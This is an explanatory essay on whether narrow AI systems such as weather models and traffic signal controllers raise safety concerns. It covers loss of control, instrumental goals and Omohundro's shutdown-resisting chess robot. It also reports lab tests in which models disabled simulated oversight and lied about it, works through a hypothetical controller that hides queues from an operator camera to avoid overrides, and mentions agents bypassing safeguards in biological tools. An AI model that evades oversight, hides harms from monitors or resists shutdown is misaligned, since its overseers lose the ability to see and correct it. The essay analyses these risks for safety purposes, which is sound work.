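# Are narrow AI systems for weather forecasting and traffic control a safety concern?

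## What makes an AI system narrow, and what would count as a safety concern?

Narrow AI is software that developers train for one task or a few similar ones, and its knowledge is correspondingly limited. Examples include chess programs, programs that sort photographs of animals by species, neural networks that forecast the weather, and software that times traffic lights. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of different tasks, or developers can adapt it to do so.

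Weather and traffic systems can create safety problems without escaping human control. A forecast can miss a hurricane, and a badly timed signal can delay an ambulance. In arguments about AI risk, people cite these systems as reassuring examples because AI that can do only one thing could never escape human control. They may well be right about control, but deciding whether these systems are a safety concern first requires defining "narrow" and "safety".

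### Four things an inspector can check

Whether a system is narrow is mostly a question of fact. An engineer with access to it can examine its inputs, its possible outputs, its training objective, and the tasks it can do as a result.

An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. It takes in numerical values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a grid covering the globe. A signal controller is the equipment and software that set which approach to a junction gets a green light and for how long. It takes in readings from detectors that register arriving vehicles and, like the weather model, has no input for email or news.

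The outputs are just as limited. The weather model returns the same kinds of numbers for some hours later. The controller returns one light pattern from a short list of permitted patterns, and how long it should last.

The objective is the score that training raises or lowers. For the weather model, it is the gap between predicted and recorded weather, which training reduces. Some developers build signal controllers with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They might reward the controller for cutting the total time vehicles spend waiting.

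The weather model can forecast weather and the traffic controller can time lights, but no change to the input will make either one do an unrelated task, such as writing a poem.

Official definitions of narrow AI are based mainly on the tasks it is designed for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl and colleagues, defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for only one specific task or a few very similar ones. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also states that narrow AI "captures a correspondingly very limited body of knowledge".

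Suppose a city uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only to choose traffic signal timings. The model now has one task, but it retains what it learned from a large part of the internet. Under the 2025 definition, the city's system would still count as general-purpose rather than narrow, because that category includes general-purpose models adapted to a narrower set of tasks and any systems built on them.

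The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is unclear in places. Both editions list AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people can adapt models of this type to a variety of jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped molecules. A model can therefore qualify within a single field if its tasks are distinct enough, but the definition doesn't specify how distinct they must be. An AI weather model that people also adapt to forecast ocean waves and air pollution could arguably count as general-purpose too.

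### Narrow does not mean weak or passive

AI safety researchers distinguish three properties of an AI system: autonomy, which is how independently it acts; generality, which is how broad its scope is; and intelligence, which here means competence at a given task. A system can rank high on any one of these and low on the others, so a narrow system, which has low generality, can still be highly competent or act without being asked.

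| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlphaFold (protein folding only) | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Chess program | Low | Low | High |
| AI weather model | Low | Low | High |
| Signal controller | High | Low | Low to moderate |

An AI system is narrow if it has low generality, even if it is highly skilled or autonomous. The best chess programs beat every human player but can only play chess. A traffic signal controller's skill may be modest, but it changes the lights all day without anyone approving each change. The systems that researchers expect to be hardest to control would combine high generality, skill and autonomy. That combination is one way of describing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches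 people at most cognitive work.

Training largely fixes how competent and how broad a model is, but its autonomy depends a good deal on what people connect it to. A chess program that passively analyses finished games for a student would act by itself if someone set it up to run an account on a chess website.

Authority here means what a system's output can change in the world before a person approves it. A weather model has little authority while a forecaster reads its maps and decides what to do. If an engineer connected its rainfall predictions directly to the controls for a dam's gates, the model would have a great deal of authority, even though it would be just as narrow as before.

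### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Neither definition is limited to general-purpose systems, so a traffic signal controller that causes crashes is unsafe by the glossary's definition as well as in the ordinary sense.

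In an accident, a system fails to work as its developers or users intended and causes harm that nobody meant. For example, a weather model might underestimate a storm, so a town does not evacuate. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. For example, someone might feed false vehicle counts to a signal controller to block a road, even though the controller may be working perfectly.

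Loss of control occurs only when a system pursues aims that its operators do not want and they cannot correct or stop it. A traffic-light controller stuck on red for an hour is an accident rather than a loss of control, however long the queue, because the controller has no aim that conflicts with the city's and a technician can cut the power.

"Loss of control" also has a looser sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really steer the decisions. This could happen with a narrow system. If a weather service dismissed its human forecasters, it might have nobody left who could recognise a bad forecast. That would be an important loss, but the model would not be working against the service, and the harm would come from accidents.

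The same glossary defines a loss of control scenario as one in which "general-purpose AI systems" come to operate outside of anyone's control. This wording excludes narrow systems whatever they do, so it is not evidence that they are controllable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 comparison of national rules, uses a definition without that restriction. That definition covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. Excluding a traffic signal controller from this definition requires a reason based on what the controller can do.

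The word "catastrophic" often appears alongside all three kinds of harm. Fortune (2023) reported that 28 countries and the European Union warned at the 2023 summit of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm without specifying its cause.

The size of the harm from an accident depends on how many people are exposed to the same error at once. A faulty junction affects a neighbourhood, while a faulty weather model could affect every country whose warnings draw on it. The size of the harm from misuse depends on what the system lets attackers do that they otherwise couldn't, and the standard worry is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

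Loss of control adds the element of permanence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, and notes that some experts take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously while others find them implausible. The statement "A narrow system could never cause a catastrophe" therefore combines three claims, and someone could accept the one about loss of control but reject the one about accidents.

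### How a trained system comes to do the wrong thing

Some failures are breakdowns, such as a dead sensor or a software bug, while others come from how the system was trained.

A specification error is a gap between the objective that developers train a system on and the result they want. Suppose the designers of a traffic signal controller want a junction that works for everybody, but they reward the controller only for reducing the average wait of vehicles. The controller can then improve its score by making pedestrians wait longer, even though no component has malfunctioned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification and gives an example from general-purpose systems. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

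Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in the training data. A weather model trained on several decades of records may have to forecast a heatwave hotter than any in those records, and its accuracy on ordinary summers is then a poor guide to its accuracy during the heatwave.

Distribution shift can also expose a fault that training had hidden. Researchers trained an agent (a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal and adjusts them to what it observes) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour during training, so a perfect training score could not show which goal the agent had learned.

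The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the coin experiment in its section on loss of control, as a case of a model acquiring a goal its developers did not intend. The agent had a single task and was about as narrow as a system can be, so a system evidently does not need to be general to acquire unintended goals. The experiment was not dangerous, because the agent could do nothing worse than end up in the wrong part of its test level.

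An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps with another goal. For example, a person might save money in order to visit Japan. For an AI system, the usual example is staying switched on, because it can't complete any task while it is off.

Laboratory tests provide some evidence of this kind of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction invited extreme behaviour, the tests show that models can take such steps but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. The argument that narrow systems cannot escape control depends mainly on whether a weather model or a signal controller could form an instrumental goal at all.

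### Where expert bodies draw the line

Much of the international work on AI safety covers only general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 limits its scope this way because general-purpose AI had progressed fastest and its risks were less studied and less understood. The same passage warns that narrow AI "can pose significant risks", with results such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical treatment recommendations. The report leaves military uses, such as autonomous weapons, to other forums.

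The 2026 edition still covers general-purpose AI, but with a tighter focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability. Its scope statement does not mention narrow AI, so it does not repeat the earlier warning. The omission seems to result from the tighter focus, since nothing in the statement suggests that the experts have changed their minds about the risk of narrow AI causing car crashes.

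*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that follows the same definitions, focuses "primarily" on general-purpose AI and uses "AI systems" to mean general-purpose ones. These documents set narrow systems aside without examining them, so none of them is evidence that a narrow system, such as a new traffic signal controller, is safe.

Other bodies draw the line by capability, which can include some narrow systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the "frontier" of AI to include highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" whose capacity to cause harm matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise covers models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized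 domains", and sets no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. It adds that the frontier shifts with the tools and permissions people give a system. A very good weather model might qualify on skill alone, although the typical system described in the document is built on a broadly capable model.

The firmest statement in the other direction comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. It treats two risks, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, as inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities, and holds that they "do not attach to narrow AI systems". This is a substantive claim, but the paper uses it only to sort legal provisions into those that concern general-purpose AI and those that do not, which does not test any system.

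The part of the rule about weapons also depends on where the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is drawn. Software that designs biological molecules is the obvious candidate for a specialised tool that could help a weapons maker. Both editions of the safety report classify AlphaFold 3 and similar tools as general-purpose, and on that classification they are not counterexamples to the rule. Someone who classifies them as narrow would have to defend the rule case by case.

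## Why would narrowness keep a system from escaping human control?

People who say that a weather model could never escape human control rarely give the reason, because it seems obvious. Spelled out, it is an argument about what an escape would require:

1. To escape human control, a system must have an aim that reaches beyond its task, such as staying switched on.
2. It must know enough about the world and its operators to work out how they could stop it and how to prevent them.
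3. It must have the means to act on that knowledge.
4. It must be able to plan far ahead, because its operators will respond to what it does.
5. Every narrow system lacks the aim, the knowledge, the means or the planning.

If all five premises are true, no narrow system can escape. A system that lacks three of the four requirements is safer than one that lacks only one, because people might later supply that one requirement, or it might turn out to be unnecessary.

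### What an escape would take

The requirements draw on two analyses of how people could lose control of advanced AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs three properties. The first is goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes over others. The second is affordances, the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none, however intelligent they are. The third is intelligence, which covers both knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

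Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of these properties would address most categories of loss-of-control risk. They also expect any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, which makes systems that can plan long-term particularly dangerous.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists three things an AI system would need before it could threaten to take power from humanity as a whole: advanced capability at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy; the ability to make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and what he calls strategic awareness. A system has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is good enough to predict, roughly as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown.

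Carlsmith assumes a system would need a lot of skill because he is concerned with threats to all of humanity. A program that resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down would be out of control even if it threatened nobody else, and resisting shutdown might take less skill.

The argument from narrowness covers only systems that come to resist control without anyone designing them to. It therefore doesn't cover computer viruses, which spread because programmers wrote them to and are a case of misuse. A virus is a narrow program that has no knowledge of people and doesn't plan, yet its author often can't regain control of it. Carlsmith mentions viruses as a fairly close analogy to power-seeking AI, but one that lacks the relevant agency and intelligence.

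### The weather model

An AI weather model meets almost none of the four requirements. Training scores it on how closely its forecasts match recorded weather. Because that weather has already happened, the model's forecasts can't change it, and the model can improve its score only by forecasting more accurately.

However, some systems' predictions can influence the outcome, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of an AI that predicts an election. If developers scored such a system on live elections, it could score higher by making its own predictions come true.

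Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it has a preference if its developers artificially give one category double weight. A weather model might therefore have a slight preference if its developers penalised errors about hurricanes twice as heavily as other errors. That preference would concern only which forecasting errors to make, so it would not reach beyond the task.

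The model's knowledge is extensive but confined to the atmosphere. Its data contain traces of people, since cities are warmer than the countryside around them. Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that its designers thought harmless. But it would be very hard to infer from a warm patch over Paris that an operator in a particular building can stop the program. Making that inference would not improve forecasts, so training does not develop the ability to make it.

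The model can affect the world by influencing people. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to a sealed computer can influence its operators. Similarly, a government may evacuate a coast because of a forecast. But to use that influence to escape, the model would need to be able to predict what particular people would do in response to a particular false forecast.

Planning involves choosing between possible actions, and a weather model only produces the next forecast, so predicting the atmosphere ten days ahead isn't long-range planning. For Carlsmith, even a system that writes business plans on request is a planner only if it uses those plans to choose its own actions.

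### The signal controller

The signal controller is a harder case because it changes the lights without anyone's approval. If its developers used reinforcement learning, it also has something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues consider a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A controller trained to cut waiting times prefers short queues to long ones in the same sense.

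A narrow system represents very little of the world. Carlsmith judged in 2021 that self-driving cars lacked strategic awareness, though he said he had not investigated the matter. As he understood it, the cars combined a route planner, which had a fairly crude model of the world, with short-term predictions of other road users' behaviour. A junction controller has much less information than that, only vehicle counts and the current light pattern. Nothing in it represents a technician, an office or a power supply.

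Suppose a technician is driving to a junction to disconnect its traffic controller. A long red light would delay the van. To cause that delay deliberately, the controller would need information that the van was coming, which road it was on, and what the technician meant to do, but the detector in the road registers the van only as another vehicle.

Trial and error can sometimes produce a trick like this without any such understanding. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders scored for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team scored for handling the objects. The hiders still learned to block the entrance to their room. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away.

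The players knew nothing outside their small simulated world, and Carlsmith finds it unclear how much they planned. They still learned to take control of resources. This weakens the premises about knowledge and planning, because enough practice can substitute for both.

A system can learn by practice only from situations that come up in training. A traffic-control system might learn to delay technicians coming to disconnect it if its simulator contained technicians, vans and disconnections, and if delaying the vans improved its score thousands of times. To resist disconnection, a system would therefore need either a broad understanding of the world or training that repeatedly rewarded the behaviour.

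### The chess robot that resists shutdown

Omohundro (2008) seems to reject the argument from narrowness altogether. He opens *The Basic AI Drives* by asking what harm could come from building a chess-playing robot. He answers that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off and will try to break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

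In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro brought up a chess robot, an example that is supposed to sound harmless. He was replying to a speaker on the ethics of military robots, who had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains the reasoning. The robot has a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a future in which someone unplugs it scores very low. A robot that always chooses the action with the highest expected score will therefore adopt an instrumental goal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends.

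The logic is simple, but the robot needs a lot of ability to act on it. It has to foresee that a person could unplug it, recognize that it would then miss games, and find a way to stop the person. Copying itself to other machines would also take hacking skills. So even though the robot's goal concerns only chess, it has to be competent at dealing with people, power supplies and computer security.

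Real chess programs don't work this way. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. He also notes that the model inside AlphaGo, a related program, is limited to the Go board. A chess program's model is likewise limited to the chessboard. The program compares sequences of legal moves, and unplugging the computer is not a legal move, so it doesn't enter the calculation however many moves ahead the program looks.

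Omohundro and the people who consider narrow systems controllable can therefore both be right. A narrow goal gives no protection if the system pursuing it is broadly capable, but a system with narrow competence cannot work out that shutdown threatens its goal or do anything about it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* describes a similar thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch a cup of coffee disables its own off-switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot's goal is very modest, but it understands what an off-switch does and can reach it.

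Nobody has built either robot. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call arguments like Omohundro's "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". They also say his claim is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", which excludes an ordinary chess program. The laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight involved general-purpose models, so they also provide little evidence about systems with narrow competence.

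### Can a bounded task protect a capable system?

Omohundro's robot has a goal with no end point. It could always win another game, so it always loses something if someone unplugs it. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that developers can get the benefits of very advanced AI from a collection of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* explains that a service, in Drexler's sense, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

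A chess service might receive a position, work on it for up to a minute and return a move. Shutting it down afterwards would not interfere with its goal, because its task would be finished. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would lead to instrumental goals such as self-preservation, but denies that all goals would. He also argues that people can constrain a system's capabilities by restricting the information and resources it receives.

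A weather model fits this description well, since each run starts with one set of measurements and ends with a forecast. A signal controller fits less well because traffic keeps arriving, but its developers can still decide how far into the future its score extends.

Bengio and colleagues disagree with Drexler about how much a safe system can know. They argue that if developers choose a domain that gives the system no dangerous expertise, such as in persuasion or hacking, there can be strong assurances that it cannot escape by itself, even if it is superhuman at its task. Drexler argues that a system can keep to a limited task while knowing a great deal about the world. His examples include translation, which improves when the system has broad knowledge.

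If Drexler is right, some systems that are not narrow could also be safe. But their safety would depend on whether they had learned the bounded goal their developers intended, and goals are much harder to inspect than inputs and outputs. The coin-collecting agent got a perfect training score while pursuing the wrong goal. Narrow competence is the more dependable protection because a system with little knowledge and few possible actions won't escape human control even if its goal is wrong.

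Carlsmith sees some promise in short-term goals, because a system with little time has less to gain from deceiving people or collecting resources. But he warns that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm quickly.

He makes a separate case for specialised systems, meaning ones that understand their situation but are good at few things. An AI expert in one kind of scientific research, but not in hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Such a system would still understand that people could switch it off, so its safety would depend on its lacking the skill to stop them, whereas a weather model lacks both the understanding and the skill.

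### An operator override, worked in numbers

A traffic signal controller's training score can reward it for avoiding shutdown. The following example is invented, including its numbers.

Suppose a controller earns 1 point for every ten-second step in which traffic flows well. Its developers multiply a point's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a point two steps away is worth 0.99 × 0.99 now. If an operator overrides the controller, the run ends and the controller earns no more points.

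With no overrides, the total value V is the point from this step plus 0.99 times the same total again:

V = 1 + 0.99 × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance of an override after each step. The controller has only a 98% chance of reaching the next step, so:

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9702) ≈ 33.6.

A small chance of an override has removed about two-thirds of the value. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that raises the score more common, so it will favour anything the controller can do to make overrides rarer, even if nobody programs the controller to stay switched on.

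However, the controller can change only the signal timings. If operators step in for reasons unrelated to the timings, such as parades, no choice of timings will reduce the 2%, so the controller can't learn to reduce it.

If the timings do affect the chance of an override, the controller can learn to reduce it. Suppose operators step in when they see a long queue on a side street. One timing plan favours the main road, earning 1 point per step with a 2% risk of an override at each step. A more balanced plan earns only 0.9 points per step but has a 1% risk. The balanced plan is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 45.2, compared with 33.6 for the first plan. Training would therefore favour the balanced plan even though it moves traffic less well at each step, and the city would probably welcome that result.

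Training could also produce a bad result, such as a controller that keeps its worst queue where the operators can't see it. Suppose the junction has two side streets and the operators have a camera on only one. The controller could make drivers on the other street wait. If this kept the full 1 point per step and halved the override risk, it would be worth about 50.3, more than either of the other plans, so training would favor it.

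That would be a specification error and would harm the drivers, but it would not be loss of control, because the override button would work as well as before. The controller can make operators less likely to press the button, but none of its light patterns can disconnect the button.

The pressure to avoid overrides also depends on the developers' choices. If their simulator contains no operators, the main-road plan is worth 100 points and the balanced plan 90, so training gives the system no tendency to avoid overrides. The same is true if the simulator keeps awarding points while an operator runs the junction, provided the operator moves traffic as well as the system does.

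A shorter horizon also reduces the incentive to avoid overrides. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the value is 2 without overrides and about 1.96 with a 2% risk of them, so avoiding them adds only about 0.04.

Even where training creates pressure to stay on, the finished traffic controller may not have that aim. Drexler stresses that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards in the way a rational agent seeks benefits. Training uses the score to shape a rule for choosing light patterns, and developers install that rule at the junction. The rule might include a habit of avoiding certain queues without any representation of overrides. Drexler still accepts that systems driven by reinforcement learning are potentially dangerous.

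### What the theorems on power-seeking assume

In the override example, the reward stops when the system does, so the system unsurprisingly earns more reward by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a proof of a more general result in 2021. Carlsmith cites an earlier version as a formal counterpart to his own reasoning about power.

Having more options makes it more likely that a good one is among them. Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If every ranking of the five outcomes is equally likely, shutdown comes first in one-fifth of the rankings. Staying on is the best choice in the rest, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of staying on.

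Turner and colleagues showed that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open in this way is optimal for most reward functions. Their theorems describe optimal behaviour in a fully specified environment, and training usually falls short of that. "Most" also means most possible reward functions, and developers do not choose theirs at random.

The assumption that matters most for a signal controller is that the theorems compare outcomes the agent's actions can bring about. If the controller's environment consists of queues and light patterns, one might expect it to avoid gridlock, which leaves it with few useful options. The theorems imply nothing about the off-switch unless some sequence of light patterns can affect whether a person uses it. They therefore support Omohundro's reasoning about robots that can reach their own plugs, but do not extend it to systems that cannot.

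### Could a narrow system gain what it lacks?

Bengio and colleagues write that agency risks "cannot be entirely eliminated even in narrow AI systems", but that people might operate such systems safely if the limits on their capabilities made the risk small enough. They note that several narrow agents might collude, and they worry that a self-preserving narrow system might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

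*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives some reason to doubt that a forecasting system could do this alone. Responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI could rapidly increase its own intelligence, Benthall examined how a system that makes predictions might improve itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently improve the assumptions it started with before seeing any data. Any further improvement would require better data, which it could get only by interacting with the world.

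Even a weather model that could rewrite its own code would therefore still have no information about its operators. It might produce the same forecast in half the time, but its temperature and pressure readings would contain nothing about how a weather office works. Benthall's argument is less reassuring about a system that can already gather new information or acquire hardware, and he does not present the argument as decisive.

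Weather models and signal controllers are more likely to gain new abilities from people than to develop them on their own. An engineer can retrain the system on different data, connect it to other equipment or replace it with a general-purpose model. The conclusion that a system can't escape human control applies only to the version somebody checked, so the system needs to be checked again after a major upgrade.

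### Inability is not the same as good aims

The argument is strong for an ordinary weather model or signal controller. Of the four requirements, the weather model has only an influence over people, which it has no way to use. The controller may have a goal and certainly has some means, but it lacks the knowledge and reach to use them against its operators. The risk that either system will escape human control by itself is very small.

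That conclusion concerns only what the systems can do, so it would hold even if their aims were bad. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it is supposed to supply. Its objectives are faulty and the harm may be serious, but it doesn't try to keep control of the grid when people intervene, so they can correct it once they notice the problem.

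The same applies to the controller that keeps its queue out of the camera's view. Its operators would object to what it has learned, but they remain in charge because it can only change the lights. If every override has worked for ten years, that is because the controller had no means of blocking one. The city can't use that record to predict what a more capable system would do if developers trained it on the same score.

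## Does narrowness also limit accidents and misuse?

A system needs an aim, knowledge, means and the ability to plan before it can escape human control. It can cause an accident if it just has a task in which mistakes are dangerous and enough authority for a mistake to take effect before anyone catches it. In misuse, a person supplies the aim and the plan, so the system only has to perform its task well. A weather model's lack of aims is a good reason to think it won't escape, but we can't infer from that how much harm a narrow system can do through accidents or misuse.

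Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence, but argues that many other serious risks do not. For example, an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities. The article predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

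It cites GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered its users excessively and may have played a part in several suicides. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so the example shows that AI can do harm without matching human intelligence, but not that narrow AI can. Specialised scientific software is better evidence that narrow AI can do harm.

### A drug-design program with its objective reversed

The Swiss government runs a conference series on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to talk about how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the resulting experiment in 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, they write that they had never thought about misuse before.

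The company had a program that invents molecules, guided by a score based on other models' predictions of what each molecule would do in the body. Normally the score rises if a molecule looks likely to act on a disease and falls if it looks toxic. For the conference, the team made the score rise with toxicity as well.

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the models predicted that they would be more toxic than the known ones.

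The program worked as well as before, and it contained no representation of weapons. If someone had done this to poison people, it would clearly have been misuse.

The experiment did not show that the new molecules were poisonous, because nobody made or tested any of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, calls them "highly toxic", but that was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, concludes that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, and that this hazard doesn't depend on whether these molecules would work. The known warfare agents in the output suggest that the search was moving toward toxic compounds. The predictions for the new molecules are harder to trust, especially for those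 that differ a lot from the molecules in the training data.

Making a weapon also takes much more than a design. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal says that such tools may help an extremely motivated group, such as a state weapons programme. But the group would still need advanced chemistry and engineering skills, and the right materials, to make the compounds and handle them safely. This is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough such weapons.

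The disagreement is mostly about which step holds attackers back. A group that can't make a known nerve agent gains nothing from a list of new ones. According to King's College London, the team answers that many companies will make chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making extremely toxic new ones. If so, a group could pay a company to do some of the chemistry it can't do itself, though it would still have to handle and use the product.

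The risk of misuse also depends on how much access people have to the program. The team could reverse the objective because it controlled the software. A customer who could only submit requests through a website would find that much harder. Ekins recommends this kind of controlled access, along with waiting lists for new users and more training for scientists in how others might misuse their work.

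### Biological design tools

AI tools that help biologists design proteins or predict the effects of mutations raise similar concerns. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that models which speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen.

The index in that title is a 2025 assessment by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results. The assessors rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29, about half, were in neither group, so working in biology doesn't by itself make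 a tool a serious concern. The ratings describe what the tools could contribute to an attack and don't estimate how likely an attack is.

Some biological tools, like AlphaFold 3, arguably aren't narrow. The molecule generator is a cleaner example because it had one job.

Ratings like these also go out of date. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its spring 2026 review. RAND is building a website to assess new tools as they appear.

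The usual reply is that a narrow tool is little use without a skilled user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from an industry body of advanced AI developers, supports this. Many advanced tools require expertise in both biology and computing. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write custom scripts and interpret technical results.

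However, this protection comes from the shortage of experts, and general-purpose AI may make experts less necessary. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND evaluation in which agents built on language models could already do some of the initial work of selecting and operating biological tools. It also cites July 2026 RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside each tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. The paper calls its conclusions preliminary, but if they are right, a tool could become more dangerous without changing, because more people would be able to use it.

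An attacker would still need physical materials. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that proposes nine measures, including disrupting access to those materials and protecting tools and data. A year earlier, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had done significant work on evaluating the risk but that practical steps to reduce it were "underdeveloped".

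### The crash of 6 May 2010

Accidents can happen without a malicious user, and the programs involved can be very simple. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and their staffs released their findings in September 2010. The CFTC lists the findings on its page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length.

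A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Selling a small, fixed share of a market's trading volume can be risky because volume can rise without any increase in the number of people who want to keep what they buy. As an invented example, suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of that volume, or 900. Other firms' programs buy the 900 and quickly resell them to one another, which pushes the volume up to 40,000. The first program now sells 3,600 a minute, although no more people want to keep the contracts than before.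 The price drops, other programs respond by selling, and the volume rises again.

High-speed trading firms and other intermediaries absorbed the first sales that day, but their capacity was small. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of the firms they classed as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

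The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 5.49% in five minutes. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds went through at least 60% away from their starting prices.

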